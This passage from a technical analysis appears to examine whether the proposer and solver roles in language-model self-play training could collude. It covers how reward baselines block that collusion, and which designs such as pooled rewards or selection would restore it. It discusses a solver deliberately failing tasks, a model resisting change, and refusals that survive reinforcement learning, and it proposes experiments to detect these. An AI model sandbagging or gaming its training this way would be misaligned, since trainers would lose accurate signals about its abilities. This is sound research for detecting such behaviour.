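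Subtracting the role's average reward leaves a positive mean on the easy task, but on average this doesn't reward the solver for being given that task. An answer's probability can rise only if the probabilities of other answers fall, so a bonus that is the same for every possible answer to a question cancels out over many samples. In any one sample, the bonus makes the answer the solver gave slightly more likely, which adds noise. Absolute Zero's settings appear to give the solver only one training answer per task, so there is no group of answers from which to calculate a task average.

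Subtracting each role's average reward protects against the two going easy on each other in a different way. If the proposer made every task in a batch easier, the solver's average reward would rise, but the algorithm would subtract that higher average, so the solver's advantages would still sum to zero.

In all but the simplest world that Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested, Alice's and Bob's networks each predict the reward to expect from the current state, and the algorithm subtracts that prediction from the reward received. Bob's network also receives the state he has to reach, so its prediction can differ from task to task. If the prediction is accurate, Bob gets no credit for being given a nearby target.

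These averages protect the solver's training but would not protect a proposer that received the solver's raw reward. The algorithm would compare that proposer's tasks with one another and favour the easier ones, because the solver gets higher rewards on them. A designer could share the solver's advantages instead, but when the algorithm subtracts each task's average, the advantages have a mean of zero on every task and would give the proposer no training signal. A shared term of this kind can only have an effect if it includes the part of the reward that favours easy tasks.

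### When the incentive would return

The most direct way to restore the incentive to go easy on each other is to credit both roles with the sum of their rewards. This brings back the cross terms, so the table of totals then predicts the direction of training. Sharing rewards this way would be risky in a system with a judge, such as *Multi-Agent Evolve*. If the Judge received the Proposer's and Solver's rewards as well as its formatting reward, it would earn the most by giving full marks to every question and answer.

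Language models can learn from shared rewards. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) reports significant improvements in both cooperative and partly competitive games after ten rounds of self-play, in which models learned by imitating selected games they had played. The paper suggests that ten rounds may have been too few for the model to overfit to cooperation with itself. The games had their own scoring, and neither player set tasks for the other. The result suggests that a proposer and solver with a pooled reward could learn to work together, but it doesn't show how quickly they would learn to rely on easy tasks.

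Credit that extends across rounds could have a similar effect without pooling. Suppose the proposer earns Absolute Zero's reward and the solver fails every task except those it can solve seven times in eight, even tasks it could sometimes solve. The proposer now earns nothing for harder tasks and 0.125 for the easier ones, so it learns to set the easier ones. The solver's average reward rises from about 0.26 to 0.875, while the proposer's falls to 0.125.

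Failing on purpose to get easier tasks works only if the algorithm connects the failures with the easier tasks that arrive many updates later. The systems in this family don't do that for the solver, because they reward each answer based only on the task it attempts. A failed attempt at a task that another attempt solved earns less than the group's average.

The robot arm setup comes closest to giving players credit across rounds, because an episode can contain several goals and training counts later rewards. Its rules discourage Bob from failing on purpose. A miss ends his turns, and it can't make Alice's next goal easier, because she doesn't observe his results.

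Selection could also restore the incentive to go easy. If a designer trained many proposer–solver pairs and kept only those with the highest combined reward, this would favour pairs that went easy on each other, even if each role trained only on its own reward. Tuning a system's settings to maximise its training reward would have a similar but milder effect. SOAR avoids this by choosing which student to keep based on accuracy on hard reference problems, a score that easy tasks don't directly raise.

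### Could shared weights be enough?

When one network plays both roles, the roles might learn to collude even with separate rewards. Although the formula may have no cross terms, both rewards update the same weights, so a behavior that benefits both roles might spread from one to the other.

When the proposer and solver share a model, training one role can affect the other. In Self-play SWE-RL, Wei and colleagues trained the shared model only to inject bugs, and it got worse at repairing them. Jiang and colleagues consider the transfer of knowledge between roles a key advantage of their design, because practice at writing valid problems should help the model solve them.

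The argument for such a gain is strongest in the injection experiment, where one network both injects bugs and repairs them. The injector earns more when the solver fails, at least while the solve rate is above 0.26. If an update happened to make the network slightly worse at repairing bugs, the injector's rewards would rise in the next round. Over many rounds, training might then favour weights that inject well and repair badly, and the solver would in effect be failing for the proposer's benefit.

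Higher rewards for the proposer don't necessarily reinforce the change that produced them. In any round, all the proposer's tasks face the same solver. If that solver has become weaker, the rewards for all of these tasks tend to rise together, and subtracting the average removes the common increase. The algorithm can learn that one task earned more than another, but not that a change in the solver's weights raised the average. To learn that, it would need to compare different versions of the network, as selection between pairs does, or include the cross term that credits answers with the proposer's reward.

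Shared weights can therefore carry a habit from one role to the other, but the proposer's reward does not specifically favour carrying over habits that help the proposer, so the drift could help or hurt it. The solver's own reward also discourages any drift towards failure. If the solver fails one of its eight attempts at a task, GRPO gives the failed attempt an advantage of −0.875 before rescaling. Wei and colleagues explain the lower repair score more simply, by the fact that the model trained only as an injector got no practice at repairing bugs.

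A more capable model might collude without being reinforced for it. It might recognise from the two prompts that it plays both roles in the same training run, and already be inclined to protect its other role's reward or to resist being changed. Separate rewards would discourage some forms of this. A proposer would earn zero for tasks the solver always solved, which is below the average for its other tasks, and a solver that occasionally failed on purpose would earn less on those attempts than on its others.

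Under GRPO, this correction would not apply to a solver that failed every attempt at a task. Every advantage would be zero, whether the solver was refusing the task or found it too hard. Under Absolute Zero's rule, the proposer would also earn nothing for the task and would learn to avoid others like it. A consistent refusal to attempt one kind of problem could therefore survive training and remove that kind of problem from the curriculum. With a role average as the baseline, the failures would count as below average, so each update would make the wrong answer the solver had just given less likely. This might disrupt the habit, but it would not steer the solver towards the right answer.

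Models can be trained to underperform this consistently. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to follow particular underperformance strategies. These models resisted reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks while still doing well on related tasks. The researchers trained in these strategies deliberately, and the training did not involve a proposer. The result shows that the refusal scenario is possible in principle, but not that self-play would produce it.

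### What a test would have to measure

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a solver in proposer–solver training fails tasks on purpose, or whether a proposer sets easy tasks to help the solver. The available records mostly suggest that neither happens. For example, questions from later stages of Absolute Zero's training had lower solve rates. But a solver that had learned to fail on purpose would also lower the solve rate, making the questions look harder than they were.

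A frozen outside model could help to separate the two explanations. If the proposer's tasks became easier for a model that took no part in the training, the proposer would be lowering the difficulty. To check the solver, researchers could save tasks it failed during self-play and give them to the same weights under an ordinary prompt that doesn't mention a proposer. If they ruled out the new wording as the cause, a large improvement would suggest that the solver had been holding back.

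The most informative comparison would change only how rewards are assigned, keeping the model, verifier and prompts the same. One run would give each role its own reward, and another would give both roles the sum of the two rewards. With Absolute Zero's full reward at λ = 1, solve rates should drift towards 1 in the run with summed rewards, while the run with separate rewards should still favour harder tasks. A third run with separate model weights for the two roles would measure the effect of sharing weights.

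A weak reward signal for the proposer could still hide the difference. A proposer that barely responds to its own reward for difficulty, as may have happened in Self-play SWE-RL, might also respond slowly to a pooled reward for easy tasks. A short run in which proposer and solver did not go easy on each other would therefore be weak evidence about a longer run, and the test would need enough attempts per task to give the proposer a clear signal.
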